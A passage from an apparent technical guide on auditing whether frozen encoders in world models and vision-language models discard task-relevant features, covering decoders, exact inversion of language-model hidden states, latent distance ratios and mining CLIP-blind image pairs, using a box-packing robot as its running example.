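Researchers have since adapted such decoders to other models. *Missing Target-Relevant Information Prediction with World Model* (2025) applies the RCDM method to a frozen image-search model, training each decoder for 350,000 iterations. *FeatInv* (2025) gives a pretrained diffusion model the encoder's features at each position in the image. This approach suits encoders whose output keeps a spatial layout.

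*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) uses decoders to show the effect of editing a latent state. The encoder stays frozen, so the edit applies to the latent space that the model under study uses. An auditor could move a sealed box's latent state towards those of open boxes and see whether the lid rises in the decoded image. *Generation as Reverse Encoding* (2026) reverses an encoder in several stages. Each stage is stochastic because many inputs can lead to the same output. A deterministic decoder produces the pixels, but only from shallow features that still contain the image's detail.

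A decoder can also show the latent states that a model predicts, which matter because a planner uses those predictions. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) is an early example, in which a network predicts the latent states of hidden parts of an image. Images decoded from the same prediction had the same object parts and pose, such as the back of a bird, but varied in fine detail and background. The decoder received only the average of the predictions across positions, and this averaging may have removed some of that detail.

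### Counting open lids

Looking through generated pictures works well for noticing unexpected losses but poorly for measuring them. To measure a loss, the auditor can sample 100 pictures from the latent state of an open box and use a separate image classifier, the detector, to count how many show an open lid.

The detector must not use the audited encoder, because it would then miss whatever the encoder discards. The auditor can train the detector on real photographs, but should also have people label some of the generated pictures, because a detector that works on photographs may fail on generated pictures.

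Suppose the detector recognises 95% of open lids and wrongly reports an open lid in 3% of pictures of sealed boxes. If it reports open lids in 12 of the 100 pictures, the estimated true share is (0.12 − 0.03) / (0.95 − 0.03), or about 10%. This is the share expected after a full merge if 10% of the decoder's training pictures show open boxes. If half of them do, the expected share is 50%, so the count is hard to interpret without knowing the proportion of open boxes in the training pictures.

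The auditor then repeats the count for the matched sealed box, using the same 100 sets of random numbers. Identical latent states would produce identical pictures, so any consistent difference must come from the latent states. The auditor should spread the pictures over many pairs of boxes, because a hundred pictures from one latent state give a precise count for that box but no information about others.

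With a perfect decoder, the counts would also give the unavoidable error, U. If a share m of the pictures from a latent state show a sealed lid, the variance of the intended reward is m(1 − m), and U is the average of this variance over latent states. This calculation requires the decoder to reproduce the deployment mix exactly, which no real decoder does.

It is safer to treat the decoder and detector together as a probe that predicts the intended reward as the share of the 100 pictures showing a sealed lid. As with any probe, its expected squared error on new boxes is an upper bound on U. If the encoder keeps the lid's state and the decoder draws it correctly, the error is close to 0. If the decoder always draws sealed lids and 10% of the boxes are open, the error is 0.1, which is too high to support any conclusion about the encoder.

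For a feature already on the list, an ordinary probe takes less compute and is usually more sensitive, because it is trained only for that feature. But the auditor can reuse the reconstructed pictures with a different detector, or show them to warehouse staff who know what a box should look like.

### Missing flaps, invented lids and weak decoders

Leaving a small object out of a reconstruction barely changes the squared pixel error. Suppose the raised flap of an open box covers 48 of the 16,384 pixels in a picture and differs from the background by 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Leaving it out raises the mean squared error by 0.5² × 48 / 16,384, or about 0.0007. A brightness error of 0.027 in every pixel would have the same effect. If only 10% of the training pictures show an open box, never drawing the flap raises the average error across all the pictures by a tenth of that amount,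 so training does little to make the decoder draw it.

As a control, the auditor measures the error only in the pixels where the two pictures of a matched pair differ. Leaving out the flap then adds 0.25 to the error rather than 0.0007. If the decoder reconstructs those pixels poorly, the auditor can retrain it with more weight on them before attributing the error to the encoder.

A decoder may also fill in whatever was usual in its training data. The decoder in the robot's world model has only seen sealed boxes, so the auditor needs to train a new one on both kinds of box. Bordes and colleagues trained a decoder on ImageNet photographs, and it failed to reproduce images from Cityscapes, in which flat colours mark the parts of a street scene. They kept the same encoder, which had trained only on ImageNet, and trained another decoder on Cityscapes images. The new decoder reproduced these images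 almost perfectly, so the encoder had kept the information.

Even with open boxes in its training data, a decoder may not use the information about the lid in the latent state. *On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models* points out that, without information from the encoder, a diffusion decoder generates images from the overall distribution. A decoder could do this for the lid alone, using the latent state to place the box but sampling the lid at random. To test for this, the auditor can append the true lid label to the latent state as an extra coordinate and train a second decoder of the same design. If that decoder still draws sealed lids for open boxes, the problem is in its design or training.

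A weak decoder could pass this test and still miss the lid in the original latent state, because an appended label is much easier to read than a pattern spread over many coordinates. A harder control uses an encoder that is known to retain the information. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, trained an encoder and decoder together to reproduce text, and the pair recovered 91.8% of the tokens (words or pieces of words). Badger then froze the encoder and trained a new decoder from scratch, which recovered 77.0%. For a second architecture, the figures were 43.3% and 33.5%. The new decoders recovered most of the retained information, but an auditor who relied on them would have underestimated how much the encoders had retained.

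For the box robot, the equivalent is an autoencoder trained on pictures of open and sealed boxes. The auditor freezes its encoder, trains a new decoder on the encoder's output, and checks whether the decoder reconstructs the lids correctly. The table gives invented counts of open lids per 100 pictures, for decoders trained on data in which 10% of the boxes are open.

| Situation | Open box | Matched sealed box | Open box with lid label appended | Open box, autoencoder's latent state |
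|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder kept the lid and decoder draws it | 97 | 2 | 98 | 96 |
| Encoder merged the boxes | 10 | 10 | 98 | 96 |
| Decoder always draws sealed lids | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decoder reads only simple patterns | 10 | 10 | 98 | 10 |

Only the last two columns distinguish a merge from a bad decoder. Even the pattern in the second row doesn't prove a merge, because the audited encoder may store the lid in a more complicated form than the autoencoder does. The first row is much stronger evidence, provided the test set has the same controls as a probe's test set.

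### Exact inversion of language models

With images, a decoder produces an image compatible with the latent state, but for some language models, researchers can recover the exact input. These models are transformers, networks that compute a vector called a hidden state for each token of the input text, or prompt. In a decoder-only transformer, each hidden state depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so the last hidden state depends on the whole prompt. The model uses this last state to predict the next token.

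*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that the function from prompts to last hidden states is almost surely injective, meaning that, with probability 1 over the random choice of starting weights, no two different prompts produce the same last hidden state. The theorem covers decoder-only transformers with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. It assumes that every component is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, and that training takes a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

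The proof treats the squared distance between two different prompts' last hidden states as a real-analytic function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a plane. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. Randomly chosen weights therefore have probability 0 of giving both prompts the same last hidden state. Because the number of possible prompts is finite, the probability of any collision among them is also 0. This remains true after training because a gradient step can't map a region of weights with volume onto a set without any.

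The result can fail if someone sets the weights by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same initial vector. It also assumes that weights and hidden states are exact real numbers. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, notes that such proofs don't cover low-precision training, gradient clipping, or ReLU, a common component that replaces negative numbers with zero. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the theorem from hidden states to the model's output probabilities, with the same caveat about precision.

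Nikolaou and colleagues leave image transformers as an open problem. For the box robot, exact injectivity is impossible on a real computer because a picture of 49,152 numbers at 8 bits each takes 393,216 bits, while a latent state of 32 numbers at 32 bits each has only 1,024. Some possible pictures must therefore share a latent state, but the bit counts don't show whether those pictures differ in anything that matters.

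Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions among 100,000 prompts from four datasets by comparing the last hidden states of every pair, about 5 billion pairs per model. They counted a distance below 10⁻⁶ as a collision and found none in six models. The smallest distance in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.620 after the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest hidden states, added every possible next token to each, and compared the results, more than 343 billion pairs per model. They again found no collisions. The tests cover a tiny share of all possible prompts, so they support the theorem but are not a substitute for it.

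Rounding can create collisions, depending on which numbers are rounded. Nikolaou and colleagues found none after rounding the weights to 4 bits. Von Strauss rounded the models' internal activations instead and found no collisions at 8 bits but a small number at 4 bits. This makes sense because rounding the activations directly limits the number of values a hidden state can take.

Nikolaou and colleagues also present SIPIT, an algorithm that recovers the prompt one token at a time. It runs the model on candidates for the first token and keeps the one that reproduces the first hidden state. It then finds each later token in the same way, with the earlier tokens fixed. For T tokens and a vocabulary of size V, this takes at most T × V trials. SIPIT tolerates errors in the hidden states if they are smaller than half the distance between the closest two candidates.

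SIPIT uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds per prompt, compared with 3,890 seconds when it tried tokens in random order. However, it needs the hidden state at every position. The theorem implies that the last hidden state alone identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for recovering the prompt from that state to future work.

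Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, study a method that also needs every hidden state. For each position, it adjusts a continuous vector until the model's output matches the hidden state, then tests the nearest real tokens. On 10-token prompts with GPT-2 Small, it recovered 66.9% of the prompts exactly when testing up to 2,000 tokens per position, and 97.5% when testing up to 10,000. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the improvement to testing more tokens, but they also doubled the number of adjustment steps. Most failures involved very common tokens such as "the", "of" and the comma, whose vectors lie close together. On the same 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered every prompt and was at least 27 times as fast.

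Failures of the slower method are easy to detect. Słowikowski and Majewski run the recovered tokens through the model and add up the differences from the original hidden states. By the end of a prompt, this sum is about ten orders of magnitude larger if any token is wrong. RCDM's re-encoding check is similar, but it can't confirm that the recovered input is correct when the encoder merges states. If a picture of a sealed box produces the same latent state as a picture of an open one, the match is evidence of a merge and doesn't show that the reconstruction is right.

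### Recovering the input and using it

A language model's hidden state can contain information that a trained decoder fails to recover. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe on a language model fails, missing information is not the reason, which is true in the sense of their theorem. Badger tested recovery in practice by training decoders to reconstruct text from the last hidden state alone, with a budget of about 24 hours on a modern graphics card. For three pretrained language models, the decoders recovered 35% to 40% of the tokens in 16-token passages but only 5% to 6% in 512-token passages. A decoder for an untrained encoder recovered 4.67% of the tokens in 512-token passages.

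Successful inversion is only weak evidence that a reward model can use the information in the latent state. SIPIT uses the language model's own weights and may run the model thousands of times to identify one token, while a reward model is usually a small network run once. Suppose an encoder copies every pixel of the picture into the latent state. Inversion is then trivial, but if the box can appear anywhere in the picture, a linear reward model still can't recognise an open lid, because no weighted sum of pixels indicates it.

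Very small differences are a problem even when they always point in the same direction. If a linear reward model has a weight vector w of length ‖w‖, its outputs for two latent states a distance Δ apart differ by at most ‖w‖Δ. Suppose Δ is 0.001, the smallest distance after Llama's first layer. To give the two states rewards of 0 and 1, the weight vector needs a length of at least 1,000. An error of 0.01 in the same direction, perhaps from a world model's prediction, would then change the reward by 10. SIPIT can use a difference of 0.001 because it compares nearly exact hidden states.

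In an experiment by Badger, a network failed to use information available to it. He froze an encoder trained to reproduce its input and trained a second network to predict text, using the encoder's output in place of earlier passages. He then tested the second network on text that repeated an earlier passage, where the encoder's output should have made prediction much easier. The network predicted 42.6% of the tokens correctly, hardly better than its 42.3% on ordinary text. When he also trained such a network on repeated text, its accuracy there rose to 82.7%.

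Recovering every input exactly is therefore no substitute for a probe with the reward model's own architecture, trained on open and sealed boxes.

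## Measuring latent distances between candidate goal states

Measuring the distance between two latent states takes no training, unlike using a probe or a decoder, which can fail for reasons unrelated to the encoder. If an open box and the same box sealed have almost the same latent state, a downstream model that can't magnify small differences can hardly distinguish them. Some planners choose actions by latent distance, so for them the measurement is close to a direct test of behaviour.

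### The distance ratio

A distance of 0.3 could be large for one encoder and tiny for another, so the auditor compares it with the distances within nuisance-only pairs. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each box, encode a matched pair (flap open and flap closed) and measure the distance between the two latent states. This is the goal distance.
2. For the same box, encode several nuisance-only pairs, such as the same scene under different lights, and take the median distance. This is the nuisance distance.
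3. Divide the goal distance by the nuisance distance.
4. Report the median ratio over all boxes, and also a low percentile, such as the 10th.

A ratio of 2 means opening the flap moves the latent state twice as far as a typical change of lighting. The lighting should vary about as much as it will in deployment, because an unrealistically bright lamp would lower the ratio. The auditor should also report both distances. If lighting barely affects the latent state, the nuisance distance is close to zero, and the ratio can be large even when opening the flap also has little effect.

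The low percentile matters because an encoder can separate most pairs and still merge some. Suppose the auditor measures 200 boxes, and the nuisance distance is 0.6 for each. The open flap stands up on 160 of them, where the goal distance is 1.2. It lies flat on the other 40, where the goal distance is 0.03. The median ratio of goal distance to nuisance distance is 2.0, which looks safe, but the 10th percentile is 0.05. A small sample can miss the merged pairs. If the encoder merges 5% of pairs, the auditor needs about 60 pairs for a 95% chance of including at least one merged pair.

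*Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) defines a similar measure, the denoising factor. It compares the average latent distance between states that differ only in irrelevant detail with the average distance between randomly chosen states. The factor is above 0 if the first average is smaller, and its maximum is 1. It helps check that an encoder filters out the background, but it can't replace the ratio. Two random warehouse scenes differ in the box's position, size and colour as well as its lid, so an encoder that ignores both the lighting and the lid can still get a perfect score.

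### Choosing the metric and the scale

The auditor should measure distance the same way the reader does. If a planner uses Euclidean distance on the raw latent states, the auditor should use it too. If the reader first scales every latent state to length 1, only the angle between two states matters. A linear reward model with weight vector w responds only to the part of the difference between states z and z′ that lies along w, so the auditor should measure |w·(z − z′)|. Some planners use squared distance, which turns a ratio of 2 into 4, so the auditor should state whether a reported ratio uses squared distances.

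Multiplying the whole latent state by 1,000 doesn't change the ratio of two latent distances, but rescaling coordinates separately can change it a great deal. Suppose a change of lighting moves one coordinate by 10 and opening the lid moves another by 0.5, so the ratio of the lid movement to the lighting movement is 0.05. If the standard deviations of the two coordinates are 10 and 0.25, dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation turns the movements into 1 and 2, and the ratio becomes 2. The rescaled ratio is right for a probe that standardises its inputs, and the original 0.05 is right for a planner that reads the raw vector.

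### How far apart two states must be

A reader h has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the distance between its inputs:

|h(z) − h(z′)| ≤ L‖z − z′‖

Suppose the intended rewards of two states differ by d. A reader that predicts both correctly must have |h(z) − h(z′)| = d. Substituting this into the inequality gives d ≤ L‖z − z′‖, so

‖z − z′‖ ≥ d/L

If the intended rewards of two states differ by d but their latent states are closer than d/L, no reader with Lipschitz constant L can give both states the right reward. If each prediction may be off by up to e, the outputs need to differ by only d − 2e, and the minimum distance falls to (d − 2e)/L.

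For a linear reward model, L is the length of the weight vector. For a network that uses ReLU between its layers, L is at most the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a difference. This bound is often far above the true L, so using it makes d/L too small. A pair that fails the test with this bound is certainly unreadable for that network, but a pair that passes may be unreadable too.

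Retraining can increase L, so the auditor also needs to decide how large an L is acceptable. The limit depends on the errors in the reader's input. Suppose the box robot's reward model reads latent states predicted by the world model, which are typically off by 0.05, and the designers don't want an error of that size to change the predicted reward by more than 0.2. Then L can be at most 0.2/0.05 = 4. A sealed box is worth 1 and an open one 0, so d = 1, and the two latent states must be at least d/L = 0.25 apart.

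The boxes with standing flaps pass easily, with a latent distance of 1.2. For the boxes with flat flaps, the distance is 0.03, so the reward model's two predictions can differ by at most 4 × 0.03 = 0.12 when they should differ by 1. At least one prediction must be wrong by 0.44 or more. A reward model with L = 33 could separate the two states, but an error of 0.05 in the predicted latent state could then change the reward by about 1.7.

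The condition must hold for every pair of states with different rewards, including an open box and a different, sealed box. If every pair in a finite set satisfies it, some function with constant L gives all the states their correct rewards. That function may still be too complicated for the reward model's architecture, or training may fail to find it, so a probe is still needed even when the states pass the distance test.

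### Planners that aim at a goal image

Unlike a reward model, a planner that scores plans by their latent distance to a goal cannot learn to give a small difference a large weight, because the distance formula fixes the weight in advance.

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe a planner of this kind, which uses the world model of that name. To set a task, the user supplies a picture of the desired outcome, which the encoder turns into a goal state z_g. The planner tries out sequences of H actions in the world model and gives each one the cost

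C = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖²

where ẑ_H is the predicted latent state at the end. It starts with random sequences, keeps those with the lowest costs, samples new sequences similar to them, and repeats. No reward enters the calculation, so the goal picture and the encoder's geometry together define what the robot tries to achieve.

Suppose the box robot uses this method, and the goal picture shows a sealed box in the middle of the shelf. One plan places a sealed box 2 centimetres off centre, which puts the latent state 0.1 from the goal, a squared distance of 0.01. Another plan places an open box exactly in the middle. If its flap lies flat, the latent state is only 0.03 from the goal, a squared distance of 0.0009, so the planner picks the open box, which is worth nothing, over the sealed one. The encoder has kept some trace of the flat flap, but the squared distance for the small misplacement is about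 eleven times larger. If the flap stands up, the open box is 1.2 from the goal, a squared distance of 1.44, and the planner picks the sealed box.

The same problem can affect actions. Zhang and colleagues, who developed Delta-JEPA, note that a planner has little basis for choosing between actions that lead to nearly the same predicted latent state. They took 512 starting points in a two-room navigation task, changed only the last action, and measured how far the prediction shifted from the prediction for no action. With LeWorldModel, the average shifts for different actions were close to zero and overlapped. With Delta-JEPA, they were clearly separated, and planning succeeded in 100% of trials, compared with 74.9% for LeWorldModel. Both models learn to predict the next latent state, but Delta-JEPA's second loss term trains it to recover the action from the change in latent state, while LeWorldModel's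 spreads the latent states out. This difference in training could affect planning in other ways too, so the separation may not explain the whole gap in success rates.

### The two-ball study

Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, found a case where an encoder lost the object the planner had to move. In their simulation, a white ball bounces around by itself and a red ball moves only in response to the agent's actions. The planner must move the red ball to a green target without hitting the white one, so it needs the positions of both.

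They trained LeWorldModel on 64 by 64 pixel frames from this simulation. Its training loss has two terms. The first is the squared error in predicting the next latent state, which the encoder could reduce to zero by giving every frame the same latent state. The second term, SIGReg, prevents this collapse. It projects a batch of latent states onto many random directions and penalises the encoder if the values along each direction don't follow a standard normal distribution. Any difference between frames can provide the spread that SIGReg requires, as with other regularisers of this kind, and here the white ball's movement alone can be enough.

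To find out what the encoder had kept, Zhu and colleagues sampled pairs of observations and measured the Euclidean distance between their latent states. For each ball, they then computed the Spearman rank correlation between these latent distances and how far the ball's position differed between the two observations. This correlation is 1 if a larger difference in position always comes with a larger latent distance, and about 0 if there is no such tendency. It was 0.4006 for the white ball and −0.0008 for the red one.

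Zhu and colleagues call this encoder lazy rather than collapsed because its latent states differ from each other but leave out something the task requires. Replacing SIGReg with a newer regulariser, VISReg, also prevented collapse, but the encoder still did not encode the red ball.

Their remedy is an auxiliary training target. A small two-layer network has to compute the balls' bounding boxes (positions and sizes in the frame) from the latent state. Its errors also train the encoder, which therefore has to keep the positions. The target consists of sums of sines and cosines of the box coordinates, so identical-looking balls don't need to be in any particular order. The researchers remove the extra network after training, and the planner works as before.

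Each planning trial started a fixed number of steps before the target state, and the planner had that many actions to reach it, with no chance to replan. A trial succeeded if the red ball ended within one pixel of its target. Each success rate is an average over five random seeds with 200 trials each. The correlations in the table come from a second measurement, on 2,000 observations. The probe scores are correlations between predicted and true positions.

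| Measure | LeWorldModel | With auxiliary target |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, red ball | −0.010 | 0.431 |
| Rank correlation, white ball | 0.423 | 0.325 |
| Linear probe, red ball | 0.159 | 0.997 |
| Linear probe, white ball | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| Planning success, 4 steps | 1.1% | 92.4% |
| Planning success, 6 steps | 0.2% | 78.7% |
| Planning success, 8 steps | 0.0% | 62.1% |

The distance, probe and planning results are consistent here. On LeWorldModel's red ball, a nonlinear probe did even worse than the linear one, at 0.058. The encoder with the auxiliary target recorded the ball from the same kind of frames, so the frames do show it. The original encoder therefore either discarded nearly all information about the red ball's position or stored it in a form that neither probe could use.

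The auxiliary target also trained LeWorldModel's predictor, which computes the next latent state, so better predictions could explain part of the improvement. In a version of the task with three white balls, LeWorldModel succeeded in 2.7% of four-step trials. Applying the target only to the encoder's latent states raised the success rate to 73.6%, and also applying it to the predicted states raised it to 81.2%. Most of the gain therefore came without training the predictor directly on the target.

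The details of the target also mattered. When the researchers dropped the sums and matched each predicted ball to the nearest suitable real one in every frame, success in the three-ball task was only 1.7%. Designers who retrain an encoder with an auxiliary target should therefore measure the encoder again. They also need to know in advance which objects matter. For the box robot, the target would have to include the lid and the training data would have to include open boxes.

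A low rank correlation does not necessarily mean that the encoder has discarded information about an object. The white ball's correlation was only 0.423 in LeWorldModel's latent states, even though a linear probe could locate the ball almost perfectly. The auxiliary target lowered the correlation to 0.325 but hardly changed the probe's score, so no significant information about the white ball had disappeared. The correlation fell because the latent distance between two frames depends on everything the encoder records, and the white ball's share of that distance shrank when the red ball began to contribute.

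### Near-zero correlations with successful planning

Results from other environments in the same study show that a correlation near zero does not imply that information was lost. On OGBench-Cube, the cube-moving task on which Zhang and colleagues also tested Delta-JEPA, the rank correlation between latent distance and difference in physical state was 0.020 for LeWorldModel and 0.003 with the auxiliary target. These are as close to zero as the red ball's correlation, but planning succeeded in 66.4% and 70.0% of trials, respectively.

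Zhu and colleagues write that the latent spaces collapsed in this environment, and suggest that the planner may solve the task by brute force, without a strong physical representation. The probe results in their appendix contradict the claim of collapse, because a collapsed encoder could not have produced such high scores. For LeWorldModel, a linear probe's predictions of the cube's location correlated with the true values at 0.994, and a nonlinear probe's at 0.999. The scores with the auxiliary target were nearly the same.

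The planning success is weaker evidence than it appears because random actions often succeed too. *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (Oberweger, Schwingshackl and Murschitz, 2026) reports that random actions succeeded in 46.0% of trials on OGBench-Cube, probably because the cube often starts close enough to its goal. LeWorldModel, run with the trained weights its developers published, succeeded in 69.8% of trials in the same test. If 46% of trials succeed whatever the planner does, LeWorldModel solves only about 44% of the rest.

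Reacher, a task with a two-jointed arm, is a better counterexample. Zhu and colleagues found that LeWorldModel's latent distances had a rank correlation of only 0.010 with differences in physical state across random pairs, yet its success rate was 84.8%. In a similar test by Oberweger and colleagues, random actions succeeded in only 10.8% of trials. The planner must therefore have obtained useful guidance from the latent distances.

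Correlations between latent and physical distance over random pairs of frames may be a poor guide to planning, partly because random frames are less alike than the states a planner compares. Two random frames usually differ in many ways, and beyond some point the latent distance may stop growing with the physical one. A planner compares the possible outcomes of a few steps from one starting point. Latent distances could rank those outcomes correctly even if distances between unrelated frames are uninformative. Matched pairs, which differ in only one feature, are closer to the planner's situation, which is a good reason to prefer them to random pairs.

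### Comparing checkpoints

Other teams have probed LeWorldModel on OGBench-Cube, but each trained its own copy, so their results can differ even when the architecture is the same. Probes predicted the cube's position less accurately from the copy that Zhang and colleagues trained for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) than from the copy that Zhu and colleagues trained for 10. The linear and nonlinear probes' correlations were 0.765 and 0.885 for the first copy, and 0.994 and 0.999 for the second. Yet planning succeeded almost as often with the first copy (64.1% of trials) as with the second (66.4%).

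Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Forward Prediction Enough?*, probed a third copy for the robot's own state. The gripper's opening was easy to read, with correlations of 0.93 for a linear probe and 0.96 for a nonlinear one, but its rotation about the vertical axis was almost unreadable, at 0.11 or less. Zhu and colleagues obtained similar results for both features in their copy. All three copies therefore seem to lack the rotation in readable form, whereas the readability of the cube's position varies between copies. An auditor has to test the checkpoint that will run in the robot, because a published result for the same architecture may not apply to it.

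Small differences in success rates between these studies mean little. Oberweger and colleagues ran ten seeds of 50 trials per model, and on OGBench-Cube the standard deviation between seeds ranged from 5.9 to 9.3 points. Zhu and colleagues used five seeds of 50 trials in this environment, so their 3.6-point gain from the auxiliary target could easily be due to chance.

### Features that a probe reads and a distance misses

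A distance adds up the differences in all coordinates, whereas a probe can pick out one direction and multiply it by whatever factor it needs. Suppose a latent state has 192 independent, normally distributed coordinates, and a single one of them records the feature of interest. Write σ_f for that coordinate's standard deviation and σ_i for the standard deviation of coordinate i. Over random pairs, the correlation between the squared difference in the feature's coordinate and the squared latent distance is

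σ_f² / √(Σσ_i⁴)

If every coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is 1/√192, or about 0.07. If the feature's coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the others still have 1, it is about 0.0007. A linear probe with enough data predicts the feature perfectly in both cases, because in the second case it only needs a weight ten times as large. (These are ordinary correlations, but rank correlations would be similarly small.)

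This could explain the results for OGBench-Cube. SIGReg is supposed to give every direction the same variance, which would rule out the second case. However, Zhu and colleagues suggest that its corrections are weak in low-variance directions, so these may survive training. They don't report how much the latent states vary in the directions that record the cube's position, so the explanation remains untested. A simpler possible explanation is that the difference in physical state included the cube's rotation, which their probes could not recover at all. That would also have lowered the correlation.

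An auditor with matched pairs can check for such a direction by subtracting each box's latent state with the lid sealed from its latent state with the lid open. If these difference vectors are short but all point the same way, the latent state encodes the lid along its own direction. For the flat flaps, the difference is 0.03. If everything else in the scene varies the latent state along this direction with a standard deviation of 0.005, the open and sealed boxes are six standard deviations apart. A probe with its threshold halfway between them is then wrong about 0.1% of the time, assuming the variation is normally distributed, even though the distance ratio for these boxes is still 0.05.

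Conversely, if opening the flap moves the latent state a long way, but in a different direction for each box, the ratio is high but a linear probe may fail.

When a probe can recover a feature that latent distances do not reflect, the designers may be able to fix the planner without retraining the encoder. Yan and colleagues froze LeWorldModel's encoder and trained a small network to choose actions from the current latent state and the goal state, instead of minimising the distance between them. On OGBench-Cube, the network succeeded in 80.7% of trials after five epochs of training and 89.7% after 100. These figures are not directly comparable with the 64% to 70% for planners that use distance, because they come from a different copy of LeWorldModel and different trials. They do show that a trained network can choose actions well from these latent states.

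Another option is to keep the distance and add a term for the neglected feature. In the ball task, a near miss and a collision look almost identical, so their latent states may be close together, even though only the collision is a failure. Zhu and colleagues kept their auxiliary network after training, used it to read the balls' positions from each predicted latent state, and penalised plans in which the balls overlapped. With three white balls and 20,000 training episodes, the share of trials without a collision rose from 85.8% to 93.4%. The red ball ended slightly further from its target on average, but overall success rose from 61.8% to 64.1%.

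## Searching for merged states that nobody listed

An auditor can first find two situations with nearly the same latent state and then ask whether the difference between them matters, rather than naming a feature and testing for it. The auditor can find such pairs in stored observations or construct them by optimisation.

### Mining stored observations

The auditor can search a collection of frames for merged states by encoding each frame with both the audited encoder and a reference encoder, a second network with different training. People then inspect the pairs of frames that are close under the audited encoder but far apart under the reference. In a simulator, the true state variables can replace the reference encoder. If the simulator also computes the intended reward, the auditor can rank the close pairs by how much their rewards differ.

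The search needs frames that contain the distinction, so mining the box robot's training data would never reveal a merged lid. It also needs enough of these frames. Suppose an encoder discards the lid completely, and the auditor has 20,000 deployment frames, 10% of which show open boxes. That makes 36 million pairs of an open and a sealed box. But two frames have close latent states only if they agree on everything the encoder records. If it records four independent features, and two random frames agree on each of them 1% of the time, the expected number of close pairs is 0.36. The search would probably find nothing, even though the merge is complete. The merge would be much easier to find if the frames all showed similar boxes in the same place.

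### CLIP-blind pairs

Tong and colleagues (*Eyes Wide Shut?*, 2024) searched for pairs of visibly different pictures that CLIP encodes as similar vectors. CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together to give a picture and its caption similar vectors, and many language models that accept pictures use its image encoder. *MediConfusion* (Sepehri, Fabian and colleagues, 2024) explains why such training can neglect detail. The network learns to match pictures with captions within a batch, and if the pictures in the batch are clearly different, it can do so without recording subtle details.

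Tong and colleagues searched two large image collections for pairs of pictures that CLIP encodes almost identically but a reference encoder does not. The reference encoder was DINOv2, which learned from pictures without captions. They measured closeness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. Pairs with a similarity above 0.95 under CLIP and below 0.6 under DINOv2 are what they call CLIP-blind pairs. They inspected the pairs by hand and wrote simple questions about the differences, such as whether a dog faces left or right. The resulting benchmark, MMVP, has 150 pairs and 300 questions, and a model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both pictures. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Guessing gets 25% of the pairs right, and of the models tested, all from 2023, only GPT-4V and Gemini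 did better.

If an encoder merges two pictures into one state, the model gives the same answer for both and is right about exactly one. It therefore scores 50% on single questions and 0% on pairs, below the 25% expected on pairs from random guessing. Sepehri and colleagues found almost this pattern in LLaVA-Med, a medical model, which scored 49.72% on single questions and 1.14% on pairs. However, a model that ignores the pictures would score the same, so the pattern alone doesn't show that the encoder is at fault.

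Their benchmark applies the same search to about 80,000 radiology images. The encoder under study was BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images. They kept pairs of images with a similarity of at least 0.9 under BiomedCLIP and at most 0.75 under DINOv2. Of the 13 models in the 2025 results, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, getting 29.55% of pairs right, and the other twelve scored below 25%. Many of these models use encoders other than BiomedCLIP, so their failures don't show that their encoders merge the same pairs.

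Tong and colleagues present two pieces of evidence that CLIP's encoder causes the failures on MMVP. First, they used GPT-4 to sort the questions into nine visual patterns, including orientation, quantity, and the state or condition of an object. Across these patterns, CLIP's accuracy had a correlation above 0.7 with that of LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both use CLIP's encoder. But with only nine patterns, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.7 runs from about 0.07 to 0.93, and patterns that are hard for every model would also produce a correlation. Second, mixing DINOv2's features into a LLaVA-type model improved its MMVP score. This shows that the original features were limiting the model, although the test favoured DINOv2 because they had chosen pairs that DINOv2 separates.

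The nine patterns are useful for an audit even if the cause is uncertain. For example, if several mined pairs differ in an object's condition, the auditor can add "open or closed" to the written list of distinctions and test it with matched pairs.

Mined pairs are a biased test of any encoder other than the one used to find them. In *un2CLIP*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder so that a frozen image generator could redraw pictures from its output. They report a significant improvement on MMVP-VLM, a 135-pair version of the benchmark for models like CLIP. As they note, the pairs were adversarial to the original CLIP, which matched only 19.3% of them correctly in the tests by Tong and colleagues. A different encoder may do better on these pairs while merging others that nobody has looked for. Designers who retrain an encoder after an audit therefore need to mine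 for merged pairs again.

### High similarity without lost information

Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *On Erroneous Agreements of CLIP Image Embeddings*, argue that high similarity between two embeddings does not show that the information distinguishing them has been lost. Their simplest counterexample is the pair of vectors (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10), which have a cosine similarity of 0.989. Subtracting 11 from every number leaves (−1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1), which point in opposite directions. The similarity was high only because the original vectors share a large component. A linear reader can still tell them apart by subtracting the first number from the third, which gives 2 for the first vector and −2 for the second.

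The next test used real photographs from What'sUp, a benchmark whose paired pictures differ only in the relative position of two household objects. CLIP had to match two captions to two pictures, while LLaVA-1.5, which uses the same frozen image encoder, answered a question about each picture. Guessing would get 25% of the pairs right.

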